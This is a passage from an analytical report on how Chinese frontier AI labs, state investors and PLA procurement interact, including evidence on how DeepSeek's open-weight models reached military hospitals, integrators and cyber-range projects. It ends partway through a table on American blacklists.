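State ownership is only weakly related to signs of military work among these labs. In WireScreen's count, Moonshot had the largest government share, but Zhipu was the only one of the five on an American restriction list in February 2025. DeepSeek had the smallest share, yet a PLA unit specified a DeepSeek model for its cyber range in July 2026. The Pentagon added Alibaba, which no state body is known to control, to its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026.

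Zhipu fits the ownership theory best. It has substantial state funding, and the House report devotes an annex to its reported contacts with the PLA's Cyberspace Force. But the timing does not fit the theory well, because TMTPost's *Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment from Shanghai State-Backed Firms* counts more than 3 billion yuan of state capital from March to July 2025, after Washington had restricted the company. The restriction may even have led to more state investment, because a blacklisted company has fewer foreign investors to choose from.

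Five or six companies are far too few to test whether state ownership is linked to PLA access. American lists also reflect Washington's judgement, which may itself take state ownership into account, and a lab's open-weight models can end up in a PLA project without the lab doing any military work. The evidence doesn't rule out a link, but the size of the state's stake is a poor predictor of which models the PLA uses.

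### Why cities invest

Local governments have good non-military reasons to buy stakes in AI labs. TMTPost describes regional governments racing to back national champions before they go public. Shanghai's investment in Zhipu came with a partnership to build AI infrastructure in the city. Zhuhai Huafa's 500 million yuan went towards developing Zhipu's main model family, according to Caixin Global's *China's Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds* (2025). The Beijing Municipal Government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) celebrated Zhipu's listing as putting the city at the forefront of the global race.

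The financial returns would also give city governments reason enough to invest, without any military motive. Investors in Zhipu's last private round paid about 43% less than the listing price of HK$116.20. Six months after the listing, the company priced new shares at HK$1,588, more than twenty times what those investors had paid. The gains are still on paper, because the funds cannot sell until January 2027.

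Growth and prestige explain why so many cities invest, and why they invest small amounts. A state that wanted control for the PLA's sake would more sensibly buy one large stake through a central body. But the two motives can coexist, and a shareholder can introduce customers. Local government funds helped Zhipu win contracts with state-owned enterprises, according to The Exchange Asia's *China's AI Firm Zhipu Rises On Debut But Trails Hardware Peers*, and a fund could introduce a military customer in the same way. Zhipu would be well placed to serve one, since 84.5% of its 2024 revenue came from installing models on customers' own systems, as a closed military network would require.

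### Levers that need no shares

The state can also put pressure on companies in which it has no stake. According to WireScreen, StepFun dismantled its offshore structure in April 2026 under pressure from regulators, and Moonshot is reportedly considering the same before a Hong Kong listing. A founder who wants to list has to satisfy those regulators. Fortune reported that Beijing was also restricting American investment in its AI companies, which leaves them more dependent on domestic money. Officials announced one large domestic source in March 2025, a state venture capital fund meant to bring in $138 billion, Nover reported in *China announces a state-backed AI fund*.

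Beijing also influences the labs' technical choices. In April 2026 the House Select Committee on the CCP said Beijing was forcing "coordinated development" between Chinese chips and software. DeepSeek had almost no state shareholders in 2025, but it operated in a subsidised technology corridor in Hangzhou that the committee counted among the company's ties to the state.

These levers probably give the central government more influence than its shares do. But regulators and planners control the levers, and a PLA unit that wants a closed model would normally have to buy it.

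## Who wins the PLA's AI contracts

The PLA's open purchases often leave a record. The largest public analysis of these records comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. In its data for 2023 and 2024, state arms groups received most of the money, while small private companies won the most contracts. The labs that make China's best language models rarely appear among the winners.

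### How CSET built its data

McFaul and colleagues searched the PLA's published award notices for possible AI purchases using a list of Chinese keywords. They then checked each match in two ways, by applying further keywords to the project's title and by using a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, to compare the notice with a written definition. A person decided only when the two checks disagreed. This left 2,857 notices.

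The definition of an AI purchase is broad, covering anything that "may involve" AI software, hardware that could run or support such software, or the collection, processing or labelling of data. Many drones and virtual-reality trainers therefore count as AI. The definition excludes medical systems, so the data would miss PLA hospitals, where one of the first reported military uses of DeepSeek's models took place.

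McFaul and colleagues credited a subsidiary's contracts to its parent company if the subsidiary's website named one. Counted this way, 3,789 organisations bid and 1,560 won at least one contract. The researchers looked more closely at the 338 that won two or more, and sorted them into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not report state ownership.

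### State groups take most of the money

| Category | Repeat winners | Contracts | Disclosed value | Average disclosed contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |

(The 40 and the 410 follow from the other published figures.)

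State-owned enterprises won roughly a quarter of the contracts in this table but about 63% of the disclosed value. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), which makes radars and command systems, won 90 contracts, more than any other company. Eleven of the fifteen organisations with the most contracts were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties. More than half of the money the state-owned enterprises won went to their in-house institutes. One CETC institute in Nanjing won $5.1 million for a single big-data system, thirty times the average private contract.

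Charles Sun (2026) reads the same study differently, arguing in *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* that private firms are doing "most of the delivering". These firms won nearly half of the repeat winners' contracts, but they are far behind by value, and award notices do not show what any firm delivered.

The 2,090 notices that give a price total $535.5 million, only around a thousandth of China's military spending over the two years, and average about $256,000 each. The PLA published 1,039 AI-related award notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of 20%, although McFaul and colleagues give it as 16%. They could not compare the full years because a set of notices from the first four months of 2023 is missing.

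About 1,200 companies won only one contract each, and nobody has sorted them by ownership. Together they won around two-fifths of all the contracts, so the private share of the whole market could be noticeably higher or lower than the table suggests.

### Who the private winners are

Most of the nontraditional vendors are young and small. Two-thirds opened after 2010, and 208 of the 243 have less than $10 million in registered capital, the money that shareholders have committed. Defense One (2025) describes them as firms that market commercial technology with military uses.

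iFlytek Digital leads the group with 20 contracts, among them a speech-translation system and a tool to support decisions. PIESAT processes satellite data and sells combat simulations. JOUAV, a drone maker in Chengdu, won 12 contracts, mostly for drones and related equipment, which shows how far the label "AI-related" stretches.

A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded Sichuan Tengden in 2016. The company later sold the PLA Rocket Force a medium-sized combat drone, the TB-001. McFaul and colleagues call the sale one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying the PLA with a complete weapons system.

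Tengden, however, counts as nontraditional even though two provincial-level governments had invested heavily in it, because the study relies on what companies report about themselves. iFlytek Digital is also hard to classify. Its former parent, the speech-recognition company iFlytek, sold its shares in 2021, but the new owners were iFlytek executives. By the same test, Zhipu would probably count as nontraditional, although state-linked funds held about 18% of it when it listed. McFaul and colleagues accept that many of these vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state. The category is therefore stronger evidence that the PLA has new suppliers than that they are independent.

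They also find that nontraditional vendors and research institutions won 61% of the contracts for which they were listed as bidders, while state-owned enterprises won 63%. This seems to challenge the belief that state companies face little competition. But each notice lists at most the three most competitive bidders, so the figures leave out losing bids ranked fourth or lower. The true success rates must be lower, and they may not be as close.

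### Is any frontier lab among them?

McFaul and colleagues do not mention DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba, Baidu, Moonshot or MiniMax among the winners they discuss by name. Of the winners they do name, iFlytek Digital is the most similar to these labs. Only five of the repeat winners are headquartered in Zhejiang, the home province of DeepSeek and Alibaba. McFaul and colleagues find this surprising because Zhejiang is a growing centre of AI.

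This is decent evidence that the labs were not major direct suppliers in open tenders during those two years. It is much weaker evidence about whether the military used their models, because an award notice names the contractor, which may be an integrator, a company that builds somebody else's model into a product for the military. The discussion also covers only a small part of the 1,560 winners, and classified contracts are missing.

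Timing matters as well. The data stop in December 2024, and notices that name DeepSeek multiplied during 2025, according to Sun.

### What the PLA asks for

Requests for proposal describe products in more detail than award notices do, so they give a fuller picture of what the PLA wants. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) used the same search method to collect more than 9,000 requests from the same two years. They did not match requests to awards, so dividing 2,857 by 9,000 does not give the share of requests that succeed.

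Their first report concentrates on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting. The requests are surprisingly specific:

- software to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles
- programs that recognise submarines from sonar recordings, and others that work out a satellite's orbit so that the PLA can track it
- a system for making deepfakes, with a library of source material in at least ten languages, and separate tools for detecting them
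- base security cameras that recognise people in masks, with storage for five million faces
- rapid translation of Ukrainian texts
- a tool that scans thousands of people's social media accounts for signs of gambling or the use of foreign websites, possibly to check on soldiers

Much of this work depends on image recognition, sonar processing and merging data from different sensors. A better chatbot would do little for a sonar program, but it would help more with translation, analysing foreign news and advising commanders. The PLA may want that advice because it distrusts its own officers' judgement. Some requests call for large language models, and a few specify DeepSeek's. Access to frontier models therefore matters for an important part of the PLA's AI programme, but probably not for most of the items on this list.

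The PLA also wants results quickly. Many requests require the supplier to finish within three to six months of signing. Because budgets are small and they found no requests for major weapons, Probasco and colleagues think many of these purchases are experiments and that the PLA expects a fair number to fail.

A short contract deadline covers only part of the lag between a model's release and its routine use by the PLA. Suppose a lab releases a model in January, a PLA unit signs a contract for a product based on it in July, and the contractor delivers in December. The product arrives five months after the contract was signed, but eleven months after the model's release. The unit then has to test the product, connect it to its networks and train people to use it. If the product is only a prototype, the unit may never use it routinely.

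Probasco and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the PLA received workable products or adopted them. Outsiders cannot easily check their reading of the requests, because the requests are no longer online and the researchers withhold references to individual documents. They conclude that America's lead in AI models does not guarantee its forces a lead in using them. The warning is fair, but it rests on evidence of what the PLA intends to do.

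### What a private company must get past

Many of the PLA's procurement requests require bidders to have been in business for at least three years. DeepSeek, founded in 2023, could not have bid on those contracts in its own name until 2026, but an older contractor could have bid before then with a product that used a DeepSeek model.

Companies that develop or produce advanced weapons need a Weapons and Equipment Research and Production Certificate, which only about 1,000 private companies had in 2016, according to Kania and Laskai's paper for CNAS. Other military work doesn't require this certificate, but secret projects need a separate clearance, and many willing companies found the secrecy rules hard to meet.

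Foreign investment can also disqualify a supplier. Kania and Laskai reported in 2021 that a company with foreign investors, including investors from Hong Kong or Macau, could not get the licences required to take full part in military work. The cybersecurity company Qihoo 360 moved its stock listing from the United States to China, apparently to prove its loyalty. If the rule still applies, it would be a problem for Zhipu, which is listed in Hong Kong, although officials might make an exception for a company they valued highly enough.

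A company that clears these hurdles then faces the established state-owned groups. For most major weapons, the PLA historically allowed only these groups to compete, and it usually negotiated with a single supplier. Kania and Laskai add that corruption and familiarity seem to have led some senior officers to keep buying from state groups even when a private company may have had the better product.

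The PLA also bargains hard on price. Rzeczpospolita's *Wydatki obronne rosną, a przychody firm spadają. Kłopoty chińskiej zbrojeniówki* (2026) reports on an analysis by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank. Revenue fell at four of China's seven big state arms groups, although Chinese defence spending had risen by 32% in real terms over five years. The report attributes the fall to purges of the groups' managers and to the PLA's insistence on lower prices. A state group can probably survive thin margins for longer than a company with a few million dollars of capital.

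Private companies still have reasons to bid. A small public contract can lead to larger ones that the PLA offers by invitation, often at better margins than civilian work, and registered suppliers get subsidies and some prestige. These benefits may be decisive for a drone maker but probably not for a frontier lab, since two years of AI contracts with published prices total less than a tenth of what DeepSeek raised in its first funding round.

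### Kania and Laskai's case, five years on

Obstacles like these were central to Kania and Laskai's 2021 argument that American officials were treating military-civil fusion as an accomplished fact when it was still mostly an aspiration. They took Xi's constant attention to it as a sign that earlier reforms had stalled. Chinese experts estimated that only 2% of private high-tech companies did defence work in 2019, mainly in auxiliary roles, up from less than 1% in 2010.

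They were also wary of the announced sums. Since 2015 officials had announced more than 35 investment funds for military-civil fusion, with a combined target of over $68.5 billion. Some funds apparently spent less than they raised or claimed more than they had, and some of the money may have gone back to the state arms groups.

Kania and Laskai doubted that force could make fusion work, though they did not deny that the party could force a company to hand over a technology, with or without a law. A modern weapon has tens of thousands of parts from thousands of suppliers, and nobody can coerce all those suppliers into working well together. Companies also know how to stall. When the internet regulator demanded user data, the ride-hailing company Didi printed it out on paper. Tencent and Alibaba at first refused to give the central bank data for a credit-scoring scheme.

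The argument about complexity is strong for missiles but weaker for AI models. An army that obtained a model's weights could keep using them without the lab's cooperation, but it would still need the lab, or a good integrator, for the next version and for help adapting the model to military work. A single forced transfer would therefore be more useful than Kania and Laskai's general argument implies, though its value would fade as newer models came out.

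Later data support much of what they said. State groups still lead, and McFaul and colleagues still describe high barriers for newcomers, especially in major weapons. The earlier description of private companies in auxiliary roles has held up less well. Tengden sold the Rocket Force a complete combat drone, and private companies compete for AI work in numbers that would be unlikely in a closed market.

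The 2% figure from 2019 and the 72% figure for repeat AI suppliers don't show how fast things changed between 2019 and 2024, because they are shares of different groups. The first is the share of all private high-tech companies that did defence work, and the second is the share of the PLA's regular AI suppliers that are nontraditional vendors. Both can be true at once. If a country had 100,000 private high-tech companies and 2% of them did defence work, those 2,000 could easily outnumber the state suppliers.

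By 2023 Kania herself thought fusion might matter most in newer fields, such as space, cyberspace, the deep sea and AI. The PLA's requests for submarine detection and satellite tracking fit that view. They show where the PLA seeks help from outside its old suppliers, but not whether fusion policy led to that help.

Nobody has yet separated the effect of military-civil fusion from that of other changes in those years. McFaul and colleagues count 73 nontraditional vendors that opened between 2015 and 2017, just as Xi was making fusion a national strategy. But China's civilian technology sector was also growing fast, and many of these companies might have opened anyway. Researchers also lack comparable contract data from before the reforms to use as a baseline.

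### Corruption and the purges

In February 2026 the PLA banned Shanxi 100 Trust, one of its more prominent AI contractors, from all military procurement for a year. The company had submitted falsified documents in a bid, according to a penalty notice from the Cyberspace Force's procurement department. Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company with 266 employees, had secrecy clearance and had won some of the largest contracts to install DeepSeek's models.

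Sun takes the case as a sign that the PLA wants more AI than capable companies can supply, which tempts bidders to exaggerate. One ban is weak evidence for a claim about the whole market, and it also shows that someone was checking the paperwork. But it is a good reason not to assume that every contract produces a working system.

Corruption higher up has done damage that is easier to measure. A database at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, lists more than 100 generals and lieutenant generals the leadership has removed, many of them in connection with procurement. Scarazzato, Tian and colleagues (2025) at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) found in *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-producing and Military Services Companies, 2024* that the arms revenues of China's largest producers fell by 10% in 2024 as corruption allegations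 delayed or ended several major contracts.

SIPRI recorded the steepest drop, 31%, at NORINCO, the main maker of tanks and other land systems. Leadership changes at NORINCO and the missile maker CASC led to government reviews and project delays, and deliveries of military aircraft slowed, according to Arab News' *China's military firms struggle as corruption purge bites, report says*.

The number of AI award notices grew by a fifth while revenue from major arms was falling. A $170,000 contract probably needs fewer senior signatures than a missile programme, which would make it less vulnerable when generals disappear.

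The big state groups have since recovered somewhat. Sputnik's *中国八家公司进入2025年全球百强军工企业* (2026), a Russian state outlet's account of SIPRI's newest figures, reports that the eight largest Chinese companies grew by 3.2% in 2025. VnExpress' *Doanh thu quốc phòng Trung Quốc hồi phục sau chiến dịch 'đả hổ'* (2026) describes the recovery as a sign that military modernisation is speeding up. But *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-producing and Military Services Companies, 2025* (Lopes da Silva, 2026) puts worldwide growth at 7.7%. NORINCO also grew by 7.7%, but it remains about a quarter below its 2023 level because of the previous year's collapse.

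Sun suggests that the purges may have helped private AI companies. State groups relied on long relationships with procurement officers, and many of those officers are gone, so a company that can deliver quickly has a better chance. This is plausible, and it would explain why AI notices kept increasing in 2025 while the purges deepened. But the purges have also weakened the offices that approve and oversee purchases, which could delay putting delivered prototypes into routine use. The CSET data end too early to show whether the private share of contracts has grown since.

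## How DeepSeek's models reached the PLA

CSET's award data end in December 2024. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous. R1 works through a problem in writing before it answers, and anyone can download its weights. Within weeks of the release, military buyers were asking for DeepSeek's models by name.

### The first two months

The first reported military user of R1 is the general hospital of the Central Theatre Command, which is responsible for defending Beijing. The hospital announced that it had authorised "embedded deployment" of a model called R1-70B to suggest treatment plans to its doctors. Daily Excelsior's *China's PLA deploys AI tool 'DeepSeek' in military hospitals, non-combat functions*, which relays a newspaper report of 23 March, dates the announcement to earlier that month. The Independent reported that the hospital kept all the data on local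 servers.

Buyers had acted earlier. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, identifies a February procurement document as the earliest from the PLA or the arms industry to name DeepSeek. That month the state arms group NORINCO unveiled the P60, a self-driving military vehicle "powered by DeepSeek", according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Jerusalem Post. McFaul and Bresnick report in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that a military unit in Anhui Province asked in March for a cyber range that could work with DeepSeek's models.

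| Date in 2025 | Event | Grade of evidence | Days after R1's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Earliest known procurement document naming DeepSeek | Request or award (Haver does not specify) | 12–39 |
| February | NORINCO unveils the P60 | Product announcement only | 12–39 |
| 1–22 March | Central Theatre Command hospital announces R1-70B | Use, by the hospital's own account | 40–61 |
| 11 March | The contractor TRS announces a strategic simulation model built on R1 | Product announcement only | 50 |
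| March | Anhui unit asks for a cyber range | Request | 40–70 |

The access lag for R1 was therefore at most 40 to 61 days. It may have been shorter, because a unit that downloaded the model quietly would have left no trace. The figure covers one hospital's medical work, so it is weak evidence of the lag at command posts. Nobody has published how many of the hospital's doctors used the model or how often, so the fielding lag is unknown.

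In the best-known early case of the PLA using a Chinese frontier lab's model, the hospital installed "R1-70B". This was almost certainly a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, on R1's answers. The full R1, DeepSeek's best model, has 671 billion parameters (numerical weights).

An older DeepSeek model may have reached the PLA before R1 was released. TRS, which sells tools for gathering intelligence from public sources, says in its annual report that it rebuilt its own language model on one of DeepSeek's in April 2024, nine months before that release. It says customers for a version specialised in intelligence work include the PLA's National Defence University and "multiple defense departments". This would count as delivery, but the only evidence is TRS's own claims, and Haver warns that such companies have reason to oversell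 their products.

### How many notices name DeepSeek

Three groups have counted the procurement notices, and each counted something different. Haver found more than 150 references to DeepSeek in PLA and arms-industry procurement documents by late May 2025, with some documents counted more than once. Most date from March or later, and the documents mentioned DeepSeek much more often than Zhipu's or Alibaba's models.

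Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, reviewed the PLA's procurement platform for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. Over six months they found "dozens" of distinct documents that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Private companies had won most of the contracts, so the evidence covers awards as well as requests. Cheung and Lau also report that the platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, which makes these documents a very small share of the total.

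Reuters received the Jamestown study before publication and tried to verify it. Its reporters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that pointed to DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. They could not verify all the tenders that Jamestown had seen or establish whether all the products had been built. DeepSeek's lead over Qwen appears in both Haver's count and the Reuters sample, so it is fairly safe to believe, but the size of the demand is much less certain.

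McFaul and Bresnick, writing in April 2026, give the best idea of what the units wanted:

- In August 2025 a PLA unit requested a DeepSeek-based system for translation, extracting key information, drafting documents, analysing flight paths and comparing images.
- Another request called for a command system, with DeepSeek built in, to control a group of unmanned vehicles.
- A third wanted a DeepSeek model for use with propaganda and "psychological attack" systems.

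The paper concludes that the PLA is "deploying" commercial models, which is a stronger claim than its evidence supports, because the documents it cites are requests for proposals. Near the end, it acknowledges that these documents don't support comprehensive claims about adoption.

The notices in the House committees' November 2026 report extend the record by a year. According to IANS, the PLA was looking in January 2026 for servers that would let the developers of a command system use Qwen as well as DeepSeek. A notice of 2 July called for DeepSeek or Qwen to run locally in a medical setting, where the model would draft patients' records, check their quality and help with clinical decisions.

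The most revealing of these notices is a request for comments from May. It named DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax's models, and required all four families to run on an internal military network with no internet connection. The PLA wanted to use them to write software and build AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. It listed four competitors' models together, so it seems to regard them as interchangeable. Treating them that way would be harder if each model required a private arrangement with its developer.

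Two of the most quoted notices may come from a single project. McFaul and Bresnick date the Anhui cyber-range request to March 2025, while the House committees cite a cyber-range notice of 10 July. Both notices use the phrases "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". IANS gives no year for the July notice, but it probably means 2026, since a news agency writing in November 2026 would normally specify the year if it meant 2025. The Anhui unit may have reissued or extended its request, or another unit may have copied the wording. IANS does not name the July buyer, so it is unclear which happened, and it is safer to count the two notices as evidence of one project.

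Evidence of actual use is sparser and comes mostly from offices and laboratories. FDD noted in March 2025 that a mobilisation office in Nanjing had issued a manual on using DeepSeek to help plan emergency evacuations. In May, a senior engineer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute who had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters said his team was using DeepSeek in its research. The institute is part of a state arms group that supplies the PLA, not part of the PLA itself.

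The claims about combat are weaker. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. Reuters could not verify this. That is about 200 scenarios a second, too fast for a large language model to reason through each one, so ordinary simulation software presumably did most of the assessment. Beihang University applied for a patent on using DeepSeek to help drone swarms choose how to respond to small, slow aircraft, but a patent application doesn't show that anyone has built the system.

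### From a public website to a closed network

A hospital with a good computer department can install an open-weight model by itself. A unit that wants a working product on a secret network usually hires an integrator. Downloading the weights and carrying them in is the easy part, since the full R1 takes up about 700 gigabytes and fits on a portable hard drive. The integrator also has to do roughly the following:

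1. Check the files for malicious code before they enter the secure site.
2. Install software that runs the model on whatever chips the unit has. Developers wrote much of the world's AI software for Nvidia's chips, so using Huawei's can take extra engineering.
3. Give the model the unit's own knowledge. The cheap way is a search tool that finds relevant documents and feeds them to the model along with each question. The expensive way is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on military material.
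4. Build the screens and access controls, so that officers see only what they are cleared to see, and get the system through the unit's security tests.

DeepSeek's contribution ends once its model is downloaded. Most of the cost and delay come later, and the integrator has to repeat some of the work whenever the unit wants a newer model.

Cheung and Lau describe Shanxi 100 Trust, the contractor that the PLA later banned for a year, as the only wholly private member of a national programme to replace foreign computer technology. Its machines run mainly on Huawei's Kunpeng processors and Ascend AI chips. The contracts it has won from the PLA and from defence bodies such as the state missile maker CASC are worth tens of millions of yuan and are all for AI hardware. Some of the deals that the press describes as the PLA buying DeepSeek may therefore be purchases of servers with a free model installed.

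Other integrators sell more of their own work. TRS combined R1 with a database of how events lead to one another, and says the resulting tool can simulate wars and predict how crises escalate. Landship Information Technology fits AI into military vehicles, including NORINCO's. It said in February 2025 that its system, built on Huawei chips, could quickly identify targets in satellite images and coordinate with radars and aircraft.

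The integrator DataExa, which lists several PLA commands among its clients, has been able to draw on models from several labs. In 2023 it announced a "military large model" developed on a platform that included Meta's Llama, a Zhipu model, and BLOOM, from the international research project BigScience. A year later it applied for a patent on a method of training a military model, starting from Qwen.

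### The chips

Running DeepSeek's free weights requires expensive machines, some of which American law bars from China. A model's weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. At one byte per parameter, the full R1 needs 671 gigabytes, or at least nine of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips. The 70-billion-parameter version, at two bytes per parameter, needs 140 gigabytes and fits on two H100s. This may be why the hospital chose the smaller model.

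In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100 chips, which the United States had banned from export to China in 2022. It wanted them for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling with DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B. At two bytes per parameter, the two models together need 204 gigabytes of memory, which three H100s can hold, so the laboratory probably planned to train the models further or to run many copies at once.

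McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026. One from July 2025 was for a server with Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. Another, from July 2024, was for ten million core-hours (each is one processor core working for one hour) on a supercomputer. The supplier also had to be able to offer Nvidia's V100 or A100 chips. Renting computing power would let a unit use restricted chips without importing them.

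Many other notices require Chinese technology, and McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot estimate how many American chips the PLA uses. Cheung told Reuters that in 2025 the PLA made more use of contractors that claim to work only with Chinese hardware. Reuters could not confirm this but found military demand for Huawei's chips. Academics at the PLA's National University of Defence Technology and seven sanctioned universities cited Nvidia's A100 in 35 patent applications from the previous two years and Huawei's Ascend in 15. Patent applications describe earlier work, so a switch to Chinese chips would take time to appear in them.

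An Nvidia spokesman told Reuters that small quantities of old chips enable nothing new and that China has enough chips of its own for every military purpose. Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in saying so. A PLA colonel who runs a research centre at the National University of Defence Technology told Reuters in 2024 that American restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree".

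Probasco and colleagues conclude that looser export controls would help the PLA modernise. McFaul and Bresnick add that Chinese labs trained many of the models the PLA wants on American-designed chips, so limits on chips also slow the development of those models. This is a sound argument about China's national lag. It also means a chip shortage could delay a PLA unit's use of a model long after the model had become free to everyone.

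### Reservations inside the PLA

Some military researchers are enthusiastic about DeepSeek. In one paper, researchers at the National University of Defence Technology say its design let it use about 40% less energy in training than GPT-4-class models. In another study, researchers say it suits drones because it is an eighth of GPT-4's size. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size or energy use when it released the model, so both comparisons must rest on estimates.

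Experts at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defence Academy think R1 is too big for small autonomous weapons. They consider V3, DeepSeek's general-purpose model, a better fit, but say it reasons less deeply and sometimes gives dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Cheung and Lau, who summarise this research, call V3 the more compact of the two. R1 and V3 are actually the same size, so someone probably confused V3 with one of the smaller derivatives.

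Evaluations at defence institutes found that response times fluctuated, results were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress, and the test samples were too small for firm conclusions. Some analysts also worry that an enemy could more easily study and manipulate openly published models. In response, supporters propose several layers of verification and access control.

Several of these doubts predate DeepSeek. In February 2024, researchers at the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's top research institute, warned that the limits of ChatGPT-like systems could have catastrophic consequences inside a command system. Colleagues there had already pointed out that state secrets are hard to use as training data. An August 2024 article in the PLA's official newspaper argued that such models have only the information in their training data and depend on people to supply fresh intelligence.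 This is a serious limitation on a closed network, where the model cannot look up outside information.

These reservations help explain why a hospital could adopt R1 within weeks while combat applications still appear mostly in patents, papers and requests. For DeepSeek's models, how long the PLA takes to field them probably matters more than how long it takes to get access.

### Did DeepSeek itself help?

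In June 2025 a senior State Department official, speaking anonymously, told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, which carried the interview, reported that this effort went "above and beyond open-source access" to DeepSeek's models. The official also said that DeepSeek had provided technology services to PLA research institutions. A department spokesperson repeated the general accusation in October.

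If the official's claim is true, it is evidence of fusion. But the official did not publish a document, a contract or the name of an institution. The official gave only one checkable figure about military ties, that PLA and arms-industry procurement records mention DeepSeek more than 150 times. Haver had published the same figure six days earlier, so the official's figure may not be independent, and Reuters could not verify it. Even a procurement notice that names DeepSeek's model would not show that the company helped. Haver, Cheung and Lau, Reuters and CSET do not describe any contract that DeepSeek itself won.

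In January 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), wrote to the Commerce Department that military-civil fusion makes it "impossible to distinguish between commercial and military entities" in China. But he acknowledged that no public record had identified DeepSeek as a military contractor when Nvidia was working with it. He cited the Jamestown study and the FDD brief for the PLA's later use of the models. Both rely on procurement notices, Chinese publications and press reports, so the letter adds no new evidence that DeepSeek helped the PLA.

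The letter's main finding, based on internal records, is that Nvidia engineers helped DeepSeek train its models more efficiently, so that V3 needed only 2.788 million hours of chip time. This is the best-documented technical help DeepSeek received, and it came from an American company that believed DeepSeek was an ordinary customer.

DeepSeek has not publicly answered the military allegations in any of this reporting. It did not respond to Reuters in October 2025 or in January 2026, when the request was sent outside business hours in China. The Standard's *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* quotes a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington objecting to moves to "overstretch the concept of national security", which neither confirms nor denies the charge. Washington has since restricted the company further. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland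 Security banned its technology from the systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). That order protects American networks and is not evidence of what DeepSeek did for the PLA.

American agencies may know more than they can publish. For instance, the House Committee on Homeland Security lists a classified annex to the joint report. The allegation could well be correct, but outsiders cannot currently test it.

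### Fusion or a free download?

DeepSeek's weights were on a public website, so the PLA would have used them sooner or later even without military-civil fusion. Cheung and Lau write that, given fusion, the PLA's use of DeepSeek "was only ever a matter of time", but crediting fusion would require evidence that the PLA had earlier or fuller access than a free download gives, or that it moved faster than comparable civilian users.

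Hospital adoption gives a rough measure of how quickly DeepSeek spread. In *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues searched the websites and social media accounts of China's top 100 hospitals. The first to deploy DeepSeek was a university hospital on 10 February 2025, 21 days after R1's release. Within a month, there were 37 deployments in 33 hospitals. Nearly two-thirds of the deployments they found by June ran on private installations, much like the military hospital's local servers. The remaining hospitals did not disclose how they ran theirs.

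The Central Theatre Command's hospital made its announcement between 19 and 40 days after the first civilian hospital did, somewhere in the middle of a national rush. China's hospital rankings usually include a few military hospitals, so an earlier PLA deployment could be among the 33. Even then, military and civilian hospitals would have moved at about the same pace.

Military-civil fusion is an even weaker explanation for the PLA's use of American models. Researchers at the Academy of Military Science and two civilian universities adapted Meta's Llama for intelligence work in 2024, and no Chinese policy could have compelled Meta to help. Airbnb and DoorDash, which use Chinese models, told the House committees that they had neither paid a Chinese model developer nor signed a commercial agreement with one. According to USCC, by March 2026 people had built more than 100,000 derivatives of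 Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models.

The House committees say that China's State Council has told the country to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", so a defender of the fusion theory could argue that free release is itself state policy. That policy explains why the models are available, but it gives the PLA only what it also gives foreign companies and armies. It would stop helping the PLA if the labs began to keep their best weights private.

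Military-civil fusion more plausibly explains the role of the integrators, because one of its aims is to open defence procurement to private companies, and 100 Trust has clearance for secret work. TRS showed its intelligence platform at a fusion exhibition hosted by the Central Military Commission's equipment department in 2017, years before large language models were useful enough to buy. Units that wanted DeepSeek in the spring of 2025 could turn to firms like these that were already approved. This probably saved some time, though nobody has measured how much, and a state arms group could have done the same installation more slowly.

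## Reported direct ties: Zhipu, Alibaba and Baidu

The reports about Zhipu, Alibaba and Baidu allege closer contact with the PLA than a download of DeepSeek's weights, which requires no dealings with the company. American officials say that people linked to a military cyber unit have visited Zhipu's headquarters, and that Alibaba has given the PLA data and services. A newspaper reported that a PLA laboratory had tested Baidu's chatbot. Such contact would be better evidence of fusion than a download if it gave the PLA something the public could not get.

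### The American blacklists

The US government has blacklisted all three companies, though not on the same list.

| | Entity List | Section 1260H List |
|---|---|---|
| Who keeps it | Commerce Department | Pentagon |
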